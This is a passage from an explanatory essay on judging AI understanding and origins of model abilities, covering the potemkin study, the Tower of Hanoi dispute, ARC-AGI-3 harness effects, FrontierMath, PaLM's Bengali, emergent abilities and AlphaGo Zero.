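In the first row, the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 means "no better than chance", since a coin toss would classify half the examples correctly. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models got about 28 per cent of the examples wrong. The other two rows give the plain share of failures.

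The researchers also checked whether the models were consistent. They had each model write a text that either was or was not an example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the text was an example. GPT-4o gave contradictory responses about 32 per cent of the time, but o3-mini, which writes out reasoning before it answers, did so less than 2 per cent of the time. In another procedure, each model wrote new questions related to MMLU questions it had answered correctly, answered them, and graded its own answers. Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they would be third cousins, but then graded that answer as wrong. Across all models, the grading was wrong about 31 per cent of the time. Here o3-mini did no better than the average, so a model can be consistent on one test and inconsistent on another.

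The study's weak point is its comparison with people. A failure counts as a potemkin only if a person who knew the definition would not make it, and the researchers support this with striking examples rather than human scores on the same test. The examples are convincing for rhymes but less so for psychological biases. For the biases, the models had to classify posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts in behavioural science decided which answers were right. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would probably disagree with an expert about whether a post is an example of it.

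The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates describe systems that their developers have since replaced. Researchers seldom repeat such studies. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 records, describes one completed retest on newer models as rare. It also lists a study of dentistry questions that left tests of newer models for future work.

Newer models show a related weakness. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares riddles that have a trick with riddles that have none. For example, a trick riddle might say that a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because he is the surgeon's son, and the listener has to realise that the surgeon is his mother. If the riddle states that the surgeon is the boy's father, there is nothing to work out. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the leading models of early 2026, got 98.8 per cent of the trick riddles right but only 30.1 per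 cent of the others. On 78 per cent of the riddles without a trick, it still used the kind of inventive reasoning that a trick would require. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 got 81.3 per cent of the trick riddles right and 61.6 per cent of the others. A test with only trick riddles would have ranked Opus above Haiku, even though Haiku was better at telling a trick question from a plain one.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

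Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported a different kind of failure in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

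On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five discs, but the models began to fail with seven or eight. On every puzzle, their accuracy fell to around zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, they started to write less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. The models failed at about the same size even when Shojaee and colleagues put a method for solving the puzzle in the prompt. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

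*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the test. One objection concerned a puzzle in which actors and their agents cross a river, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own is present. The Apple team had used a boat for three people and up to 20 or so pairs, but the puzzle can't be solved with that boat and six or more pairs.

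The study had counted failures on these impossible cases against the models. This objection is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases from a revised version. They added that the models mostly failed with three or more pairs, and that the three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves.

Lawsen's other main objection was that a complete list of moves can be too long for a model to write. One model had stopped partway, writing that it did so to keep the answer from getting too long. But at about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 discs, and the models failed with far fewer. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that they chose to stop early. The Apple team's records count against that explanation, because with eight discs the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. Stopping early to save space would explain an unfinished list, but not a wrong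 move.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short computer program that would solve the puzzle with 15 discs. Nearly all the programs worked, though he says he ran too few trials for firm conclusions. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data. If so, writing one is weak evidence of understanding. But the working programs suggest that the models were not failing for lack of a method, as does the finding that giving them the method did not help.

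Small slips may explain much of the collapse. If a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will complete 31 moves about 73 per cent of the time but 255 moves only about 8 per cent of the time. Its accuracy would fall steeply as the puzzle grew, even if its reasoning stayed the same. But a constant error rate does not fit all of the study's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after move 100 with ten discs, but before move 50 with 12.

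Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To rule out the limit on length, they asked for only a few moves at a time, but the model still began to fail at around eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved discs back and forth endlessly. On solvable river crossings, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The length of a solution is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. Part of the original result came from impossible puzzles, but the failure on the disc puzzle recurred.

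*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar collapses in a later model, GPT-5, which was released in August 2025 and tested on 21 kinds of puzzle at four levels of difficulty. On Tents and Keen, it solved five out of five at each of the first three levels and none at the hardest. On Mosaic, it went from four out of five to none while writing less than half as many tokens. Difficulty is a weaker explanation for its results on Solo, where it failed all five at the "easy" level and solved all five at the next level up. Five attempts per level is a small sample.

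Critics and defenders cannot say much about understanding until they know what kind of mistake the models make, because someone who loses track of the discs may still understand the puzzle. *LEAD* (2026) uses a better design for finding this out. It gives the model the best strategy and has it write both its next move and the resulting position, so researchers can distinguish a badly chosen move from a good move followed by a mistake about where the discs are.

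### New games without instructions

Scores on other tests have risen very quickly since then. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of simple video games without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls and the goal by experiment. The fewer actions the player needs compared with people, the higher the score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent. In September 2026, the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

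The two set-ups use different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward, so it can lose the reasoning behind its earlier moves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves that reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the record when it gets too long.

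In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, though the model's parameters were the same. For GPT-6 Astra, the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With its reasoning setting at "none", it scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best score in the Standard one.

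A sentence like "GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent" therefore credits the model with what it and its harness did together. Lin recommends always specifying the surrounding software and tools when describing a system's capabilities. Leaving them out can lead to false comparisons. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including the site's own journalists, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7 with 7.8, which is still a large improvement.

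The 62.7 per cent score also measures the model together with a harness, because a model can't play a game without one. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and thinks that a future system with general intelligence should succeed in it. The Provider Adapter figure is a better guide to what customers get, since OpenAI uses the same memory features in its products. Other harnesses may produce similar gains. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Strands Agents claims that its own harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent, though it is a software developer describing its own product.

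GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in the games is more informative than either total. In the Provider Adapter harness, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Its notes recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the steps it planned, all in its own shorthand. Melanie Mitchell told an audience in 2024 that "doing the right thing in a new situation" was at the core of understanding, as quoted in Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*. Her evidence at the time was that GPT models could continue a letter pattern in the normal alphabet but usually failed when the alphabet was reordered, while people did well with both. By her criterion, success in unfamiliar games is evidence for understanding, at least of those games.

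The games are still a narrow sample of new situations because their rules are fixed, nothing happens by chance, and each has a definite goal. ARC Prize mentions these limits and says it does not claim Astra has general intelligence. But at the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on this model as the one that achieved general intelligence, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

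### FrontierMath and the problem of seen answers

FrontierMath is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 38 per cent on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

High scores are weaker evidence of understanding if a model's developers have seen the questions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and, as Epoch AI discloses, had access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20 as a check. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 per cent of the withheld ones. One would expect the opposite if the model had trained on the answers, but the groups are so small that the difference may be due to chance.

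A fault in the test can also produce a wrong mark. Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One fault was in the grading program, and several models that had solved the problem got credit only afterwards.

### When success is evidence of understanding

A high score is good evidence of understanding if the other explanations for it are unlikely. A test-taker can score well on MMLU by having seen the questions, or similar ones, and a model is trained on far more text than any student reads. Memory is a poor explanation for success in a game that is new to the model, and an even worse one if the developers never had access to the game. Shortcuts are harder to exclude. The best check is to change the task in a way that affects only systems that rely on a shortcut, as the riddles without a trick do.

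Even then, the test is evidence only of the tested ability and any others that reliably accompany it, and there may be fewer of those in a model than in a person. For example, GPT-4o's explanation of a rhyme scheme was not good evidence that it could write lines that followed the scheme.

Cappelen and Dever hold that chatbots literally understand. They should be less confident of this if small changes of this kind made the best current systems fail in many subjects, and if extra time or a better harness did not help, because the systems would then look more like Clever Hans than the Clever Mathematician. No test score can change the mind of someone who agrees with Searle, but a deflationist who accepts Mitchell's criterion should accept that systems understand new situations if they continue to succeed in them, including untidy ones where chance plays a part.

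### What a strange failure shows

A mistake that no person would make does not show that a model understands nothing about the subject, though critics often conclude that it does. GPT-4o's broken rhyme shows that it lacked the combination of abilities that a person who understands rhyme has, but it could still explain the scheme and recognise the fault, which are two of those abilities. Queloz and Beckmann would say that a model can have sound circuitry for a task and fail to use it.

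One way to tell whether a model lacks an ability or just didn't use it is to change the test conditions without helping with the task. GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled when OpenAI's engineers let it keep its reasoning, even though they told it nothing about the games, so the test conditions caused part of its earlier failure. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs when it had to write only a few moves at a time. A failure that persists through several such changes is much better evidence that the ability is missing.

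Understanding is especially hard to judge from robot tests. In November 2026 the firm Artificial Analysis released a test in which nine language models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, could play a toy piano, but that no model got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed five dishes. Goddu, Noë and Thompson could cite this result if they had predicted that systems with nothing at stake would be unable to cope with a kitchen. But the main difficulty was grasping objects, and a person with numb hands might do as badly while fully understanding dishwashers. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, engineers improved the control software without changing the model, and the arms went from standing three bottles upright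 in five out of ten attempts to doing so in all ten.

### "People make mistakes too"

When presented with a list of failures, defenders of AI systems often reply that people also misremember facts, fall for trick questions and lose their place in long calculations. Chen, Belkin and colleagues used this reply in *Nature* to excuse false statements by models. The reply does refute the view that a single mistake rules out understanding. Very few people could write out 255 moves of the Tower of Hanoi without a slip, and we wouldn't say that everyone else fails to understand the puzzle.

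Despite this reply, the failures matter, because people who rely on a model need to know which mistakes it makes, whether or not those mistakes count against understanding. A teacher who knows that a pupil confuses sine and cosine can predict where the pupil will go wrong and check those answers. But nobody could have predicted from GPT-4o's good definition that it would fail to rhyme.

The evidence missing from the potemkin study would be fairly easy to collect. Researchers could find people who define the 32 concepts correctly and give them the same examples to classify, write and edit. If those people failed about as often as the models did, the failures would no longer be a reason to deny that the models understand the concepts. If the people made almost no mistakes, there would be a much stronger argument that passing a human exam does not show that a machine understands, at least for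 the models in the study. Running the same tests on the models of 2026 would show whether that argument still applies.

People who use "understands" only to predict a model's behaviour need the same kind of evidence, because the word is useful to them only if those predictions are right. They would learn little from another score near 100 per cent on a single type of question. They would learn more from how often a model that explains a concept correctly can also apply it, and how often it detects that someone else has applied the concept wrongly.

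## Who teaches a language model, and the claim that one taught itself Bengali

Tests measure what an AI system can do, but not where the ability came from. A journalist who writes that a system "taught itself" a skill is making a claim about the skill's origin, and checking that claim means finding out what people put into the training. People were arguing about how much of a machine's ability comes from its makers long before language models existed.

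### Lovelace, Turing and Samuel

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, answered her in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He first replied that machines often surprised him, because he had not worked out everything that followed from his instructions. He did not expect this to silence his critics, and it shouldn't, since the surprise may show only that the programmer missed something.

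He gave a better answer at the end of the paper. He estimated that about 60 people would need 50 years to write by hand a program that could pass for a person in conversation. He suggested instead writing a simpler program, comparable to a child's mind, and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often know very little about what happened inside it. The machine would still have a teacher even if it could do things that nobody knew how to order it to do.

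Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play checkers. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that he gave it the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but not how much each feature mattered or even whether it was good or bad for the player. According to *Arthur Lee Samuel*, a biographical page, the program played against a second version of itself. It compared its estimate of a position with the value it got by looking further ahead, and adjusted the weight of each feature to reduce the difference. After eight to ten hours of play, it could beat the person who wrote it. It never matched the best human players, and in 1966 it lost all eight games against the world champion and the English champion.

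In 1960 Samuel nevertheless agreed with Lovelace. In a passage from *Science*, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from rare malfunctions. This seems to conflict with his own program, because he had not put in the weights that made it play well. He could reply that he had put in the procedure that found them. But if "put in" covers everything that follows from a procedure and its data, including results nobody foresaw, then his statement is true of every program, and we can't use it to judge how much the programmer contributed to a particular skill.

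### "Without being explicitly programmed"

Many introductions define machine learning as the field that gives computers the ability to learn "without being explicitly programmed" and credit the phrase to Samuel, as does a summary attached to an online copy of his 1959 paper. But according to *Arthur Lee Samuel*, the phrase is a later paraphrase that does not appear in the paper. Samuel did write that a computer "can be programmed so that it will learn" to play better than its programmer, which mentions the programming that the paraphrase seems to exclude.

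The phrase is true of language models if "explicitly" refers to particular skills. Engineers explicitly program the training procedure, but they don't write a list of steps for turning a Bengali sentence into English. Schoolchildren are taught without being programmed, so the phrase could be true whether or not language models are taught.

### The broadcast of 16 April 2023

The American television programme *60 Minutes* visited Google in spring 2023, shortly after the company released its chatbot Bard. In the transcript, published by CBS News as *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, the correspondent Scott Pelley says that some AI systems "are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". He gives the example of a Google program that he says "adapted, on its own" after somebody prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know".

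James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then said that with very little prompting in Bengali, the program "can now translate all of Bengali". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, added that people in the field call such systems a "black box" because they don't fully understand them. Earlier in the broadcast, when Pelley remarked that Bard seemed to be thinking, Manyika had given a much less mysterious explanation, saying that such systems can look that way because "they've learned from us", through books and other writing.

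The program was PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters that Google had presented in 2022. The claim spread quickly. Quartz, for example, reported that one of Google's systems had taught itself Bengali even though Google had not trained it to know the language.

Margaret Mitchell, one of the researchers who had lost their jobs at Google after the "stochastic parrots" paper, pointed out that Google's paper on PaLM listed Bengali in the training data. BuzzFeed News reported her explanation that a model trained on Bengali will easily switch to Bengali when someone prompts it in Bengali. She added that an AI system cannot speak "well-formed languages that you've never had access to".

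Her point about prompting also corrects the order of events. The model had processed Bengali during training, and the prompt changed none of its parameters, so it was not first given Bengali in a prompt and did not then adapt, as Pelley described. When Google's staff tried Bengali, they learned what the model could already do.

Emily Bender objected most to the phrase "all of Bengali" and wanted to know what it meant and how anyone had tested it. She also thought that Manyika had ignored or hidden the Bengali text in the training data. She remarked in her blog post that if you create ignorance about a system's training data, its performance will naturally be surprising, a line Bjarnason (2023) quotes in his notes, *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes*.

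A Google spokesman, Jason Post, told BuzzFeed News that the company had never claimed PaLM had no training in Bengali. He said Google had trained it to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but not to translate, answer questions, or carry information between languages while answering, and that PaLM had "learned these emergent capabilities on its own". Post was right that the claim about Bengali came from the narration, but Google's executives had encouraged a similar claim. At the company's developer conference in 2022, Pichai had said that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning sentences paired with their translations.

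### How much Bengali was in the data?

According to BuzzFeed News, the PaLM paper gives Bengali's share of the training data as 0.026 per cent. Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens, so this comes to

780,000,000,000 × 0.00026 = about 203 million tokens

The Daily Beast reported a count of roughly 194 million tokens from the same paper's data sheet, or 0.025 per cent of the total. That count would match the published percentage almost exactly if the percentage left out computer code, which made up 5 per cent of the data. Some press reports gave the share as 0.006 per cent, but that would be only 47 million tokens, which matches neither the count nor the published percentage.

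Although 0.026 per cent is a small share, it amounts to 200 million tokens of Bengali, enough to fill 2,000 novels at 100,000 tokens each. The true number of novels may be lower, because tokenizers often cut words in less common languages into many pieces. Even so, it is far more Bengali than most people read in a lifetime.

The Daily Beast concluded that PaLM had not learned Bengali from a prompt, since it "already knew the language". A deflationist would object to "knew" but could still accept the correction, because Google trained PaLM on Bengali, whether or not PaLM understands it.

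### Translations that nobody had put there on purpose

The 200 million tokens refute Pelley's statement but not Post's, because a model could in principle process a great deal of Bengali and English without processing any translations between them. In May 2023, a month after the broadcast, *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster) reported how many translations PaLM had processed. Cherry and Foster worked at Google, so the team had access to the full training data.

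The team first used a program that identifies the language of each token to find pieces of text that mixed English with one of 44 other languages. About 1.4 per cent of all the pieces did. A second program converted each sentence in the mixed pieces into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and paired sentences from the two languages whose numbers were close. The team counted more than 30 million translation pairs, including 6.6 million for French and 43,046 for Bengali.

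The researchers read 100 of these texts that mixed English and French. About 20 contained real translations, such as the summary of a mathematics paper in both languages. In another 20 or so, the English and French were more loosely related, and most of the rest merely had both languages on one page. In one forum exchange, an English speaker asked how to apologise to a colleague for having been disorganised, and a French speaker wrote a suitable sentence and discussed its tone.

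Pichai's claim about parallel sentences was therefore almost certainly wrong. The method makes mistakes, and the researchers checked its accuracy mainly on French, so the exact Bengali figure is uncertain. But the method would have to be wrong about nearly all of the 43,046 pairs for the claim to be true. It also missed translations of single words and phrases.

Post's distinction between completing sentences and translating also becomes less clear. If a web page has a Bengali sentence followed by its English version, training a model to predict the next token of the English also trains it to translate. Google didn't choose that page to teach translation, but the correction to the parameters is the same as if it had.

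Briakou and colleagues then measured how much the translations mattered. They trained smaller versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on a sample of the data, and replaced certain kinds of text with others. The table gives average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

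| Model and prompt | Full mix | Translation pairs replaced | All bilingual text replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, no examples in the prompt | 12.5 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| 1 billion parameters, five examples | 14.8 | 8.9 | 6.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, no examples | 24.0 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| 8 billion parameters, five examples | 30.4 | 27.4 | 25.9 |

Texts with translation pairs made up only 0.5 per cent of the training examples, but without them the smaller model lost more than half its score when the prompt contained no examples. The larger model lost much less. For Bengali, the larger model scored 5.8 with five examples and 2.8 without the translation pairs. Both scores are too low for the output to be much use.

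Nobody retrained the full PaLM without its translations, which would have been extremely expensive. Since the effect of removing translations shrank as the models grew, the full model might have translated fairly well without them. So Post's defence could be partly right about PaLM's ability, even though Pichai was wrong about the data.

### What is still surprising

The study also gives a rough answer to Bender's question about testing. On 1,012 sentences from Wikipedia, PaLM scored 30.8 translating Bengali into English with no examples and 35.4 with five. For French, it scored 44.9 and 47.2. A moderate score on encyclopedia sentences is far too little evidence for a claim about "all of Bengali".

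But the gap between Bengali and French is small, given that PaLM's training data had about 130 times as many French texts and 150 times as many French translation pairs. The model cannot have learned each language separately from its own small share. It probably used what it had learned from English and other languages. A later model had an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that was active in several languages, and features like this suggest how that model could do the same.

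Another experiment with the 8-billion-parameter model supports this. The researchers removed nearly all non-English text from the training data, and the model still scored 17.3 when translating from the four large European languages into English, which few engineers in 2020 would have predicted. It did this only for languages written in the Latin alphabet, so shared words and names must have helped, as must the foreign text that the filter missed.

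Manyika was also right that a little prompting makes a difference. When the prompt named the languages in English, PaLM answered in Bengali only two thirds of the time. When it named each language in that language's own script, PaLM did so 99.5 per cent of the time, and the translations scored far better. The researchers conclude that earlier tests had understated the model's ability because the prompts were poor. This fits Mitchell's explanation, since changing how a prompt names the languages could not have taught the model Bengali.

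An accurate report might have said that Google trained PaLM on text in many languages, including about 200 million tokens of Bengali, and later found that the model translated Bengali better than its engineers had expected. It could also reasonably have said that PaLM "picked up" Bengali, as we say of a child who learns her grandparents' language by listening to them. We would not say that the child taught herself, even if no one set out to teach her.

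### Emergent abilities

Pelley presented the Bengali example as a case of "emergent properties". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) popularized the term and defined an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Extrapolating from the smaller models would therefore not predict it.

In their examples, performance stays close to chance as models grow and then rises sharply. OpenAI's GPT-3 models could hardly do three-digit addition until they reached 13 billion parameters. In another test, a system must decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. PaLM later succeeded with a similar design and 540 billion parameters.

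This definition compares models of different sizes and does not cover whether a model taught itself. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), some studies instead call an ability emergent if developers did not explicitly train for it. PaLM's Bengali fits that looser use. Showing that it was emergent in the sense of Wei and colleagues would require scores from models of increasing size, trained on comparable data. The 8-billion-parameter model in the translation study cannot be one of them, because it was trained on only about an eighth as many tokens as PaLM.

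### Do the jumps come from the scoring?

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many apparent jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a sum has a ten-digit answer, and that a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability

p¹⁰

Suppose a model must get ten digits right, and its chance of getting each one right rises from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 as models grow. The share of completely correct answers then goes from 0.1 per cent to 3, 35 and 90 per cent. A researcher who counts only complete answers will see almost no progress and then a leap, although the model improved steadily at each digit. When Schaeffer and his colleagues replotted results using measures that give partial credit, they found mostly smooth curves. They accepted that some real jumps might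 exist, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports evidence of them.

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation and found some support for it: small models' predictions of the correct answer improved even while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought it was incomplete, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice questions, where the model doesn't have to get a long answer entirely right.

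Later researchers agree that scoring explains only part of the pattern. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues scored multiple-choice exams by the probability a model gave to the correct choice, instead of marking each answer right or wrong. Models still began to improve only after their pretraining loss fell below a certain point. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Du and colleagues proposed defining emergence by that loss instead of by size. Under their definition, a small model with enough good training could have the same emergent ability as a larger one.

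Chance may be another factor. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models that researchers trained to add numbers, each from different random parameters. The models fell into two groups, one good at sums longer than those in training and one bad at them, even when the researchers used a continuous measure. If larger models do the same, a curve with only one model at each size could show a leap because one run happened to turn out well.

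Lu and colleagues offered another explanation that makes the abilities look less mysterious, attributing them to a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. A large model may succeed because it makes better use of examples in its prompt, which would improve its results on many tasks at once.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also observed sharp changes inside models during a single training run, but they cannot yet tell which jumps in performance reflect a change in the internal mechanism. A jump in accuracy doesn't necessarily mark when a mechanism forms. In the network that learned addition modulo 113, the circuit formed gradually, well before accuracy jumped.

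Whether a jump counts as real depends partly on what it is used for. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability still counts as emergent if a finer measure shows steady progress. The leap from 3 to 90 per cent correct is real enough for an accountant who needs the complete sum, but it may not mean that a new mechanism has appeared inside the model.

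Neither answer would show that a model taught itself. A boy who struggles with reading for a year and then suddenly reads fluently has still had lessons. A jump that nobody predicted is evidence about the limits of the developers' forecasts and may be a good reason for caution, but the developers still trained the model.

### The people behind a current model

The people who wrote the training text are the largest group of contributors. Half of PaLM's training text came from social media conversations, 27 per cent from web pages, 13 per cent from books and 4 per cent from Wikipedia. One person writing 1,000 tokens an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need nearly 3 million years to produce the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's training mix. Software generated some of that text, but most of it comes from people who had no idea they were helping to train anything. It is up to the courts to decide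 whether developers needed their permission.

Far fewer people select the data, but they have much more control. For example, by keeping only English pages, the Olmo 3 team largely determined which languages the model would handle well. If Google's engineers had filtered PaLM's data in that way, the model would not have had the success with Bengali that was discussed on television.

Post-training depends on annotators, who do work such as writing example answers and rating responses, and who know they are producing material for AI systems. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had dismissed about 500 of the roughly 1,500 annotators working on its chatbot Grok. Developers increasingly want specialists. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers, programmers and other professionals for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million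 a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. If both figures are right, its contractors work about 17,600 hours a day, equivalent to about 2,200 people working full time.

Specialists also write tasks and the rules for marking them. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 physicians helped write more than 48,000 marking criteria, which a model applies to each response. Developers can also use criteria like these to score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, where the doctors' judgement affects thousands of updates that no doctor looks at. Automatic checks and text written by other models have replaced some of the annotators' work, but people still decide what to check.

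These people teach in different senses. A chemist who writes a worked solution for a model to imitate is teaching in almost the ordinary sense. The French speaker on the forum was teaching too, but the pupil was another person. An engineer who decides how much Bengali to include is more like someone who chooses the books for a school library. "Google taught PaLM Bengali" would also be misleading, because it suggests a plan that Google apparently didn't have.

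Mitchell could correct the broadcast within days because Google had published the share of each language in PaLM's data. If a company that keeps its training data secret announced that its model had taught itself a language, a reporter would have to take the company's word for what was in the data.

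## Learning without human examples, and AI systems that help to build AI

PaLM's Bengali came from text that people had written. Some other AI systems can more accurately be described as self-taught, because their developers removed human examples from one stage of training or from all of it.

A self-taught pianist usually practises music that somebody else composed. People call her self-taught because she decided to learn, chose her own exercises, judged for herself whether they sounded right, and stopped when she was satisfied. One can check a claim that an AI system taught itself by asking who set the goal, supplied the data, defined success (in reinforcement learning, through the reward), and decided when to stop. The answers show how much of the process the system controlled, but not whether it learned or understood anything.

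### AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. DeepMind had first trained it to predict the moves of human experts. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, trained on no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that "AlphaGo becomes its own teacher". Some headlines went further, such as Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

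The program had two parts. A neural network, whose parameters were random at first, took in a board position and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. A second procedure, called tree search, used the network to look ahead before each move by running 1,600 quick simulations of how play might continue, running more of them for moves that seemed to lead to good positions. The search usually picked much stronger moves than the network did alone.

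AlphaGo Zero played both sides of millions of games, and after each batch the training software adjusted the network to match the search and the final results more closely. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.10 and the search then uses 800 of its 1,600 simulations on that move, the target for the move becomes 0.50. If the network also rates the position at 0.2, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and the player goes on to win, the target for the rating is 1 and the squared error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The training loss adds this to a cross-entropy term for the moves, the same kind of error as in the example about Paris. As the network improves, the next search gets stronger and produces better targets for further training.

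After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same method but had started from human games and hand-made features. It had won all 60 of its online games against the strongest human professionals.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on expert games. That network predicted human moves better, but after less than a day of training, AlphaGo Zero could beat it. This is good evidence that AlphaGo Zero's strength did not come from imitating people. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use and eventually chose previously unknown variations over them. It was slow to master "ladders", a pattern of captures that can run across the whole board, although human beginners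 learn about them early.

### What people had built into it

The psychologist and AI critic Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that DeepMind overstated its case. He lists several things that the program did not learn:

- the rules of Go and the layout of the board
- the tree search, a technique that Go programmers had used for about a decade
- convolutional layers, a network design that helps to recognise the same pattern in different places on the board
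- a procedure that exploits the symmetry of Go, in which a rotated or mirrored position is equivalent to the original

DeepMind's engineers left the last of these out of their chess program, because a rotated chess position is not equivalent to the original. Marcus takes this as a sign that human knowledge of each game guided the design. He also notes that the team included a European Go champion.

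The paper itself lists the rules, the scoring system, the grid and the symmetries as knowledge that the program used. It does not count tree search, presumably because it also works for other games. So the dispute is partly about whether "human knowledge" means only knowledge of Go or also knowledge of how to build a program that plays board games.

AlphaGo Zero was much weaker without its search. The researchers rated the complete program at 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of winning. They rated its network without the search at 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the 2015 version of AlphaGo. Even that network had been trained using the search.

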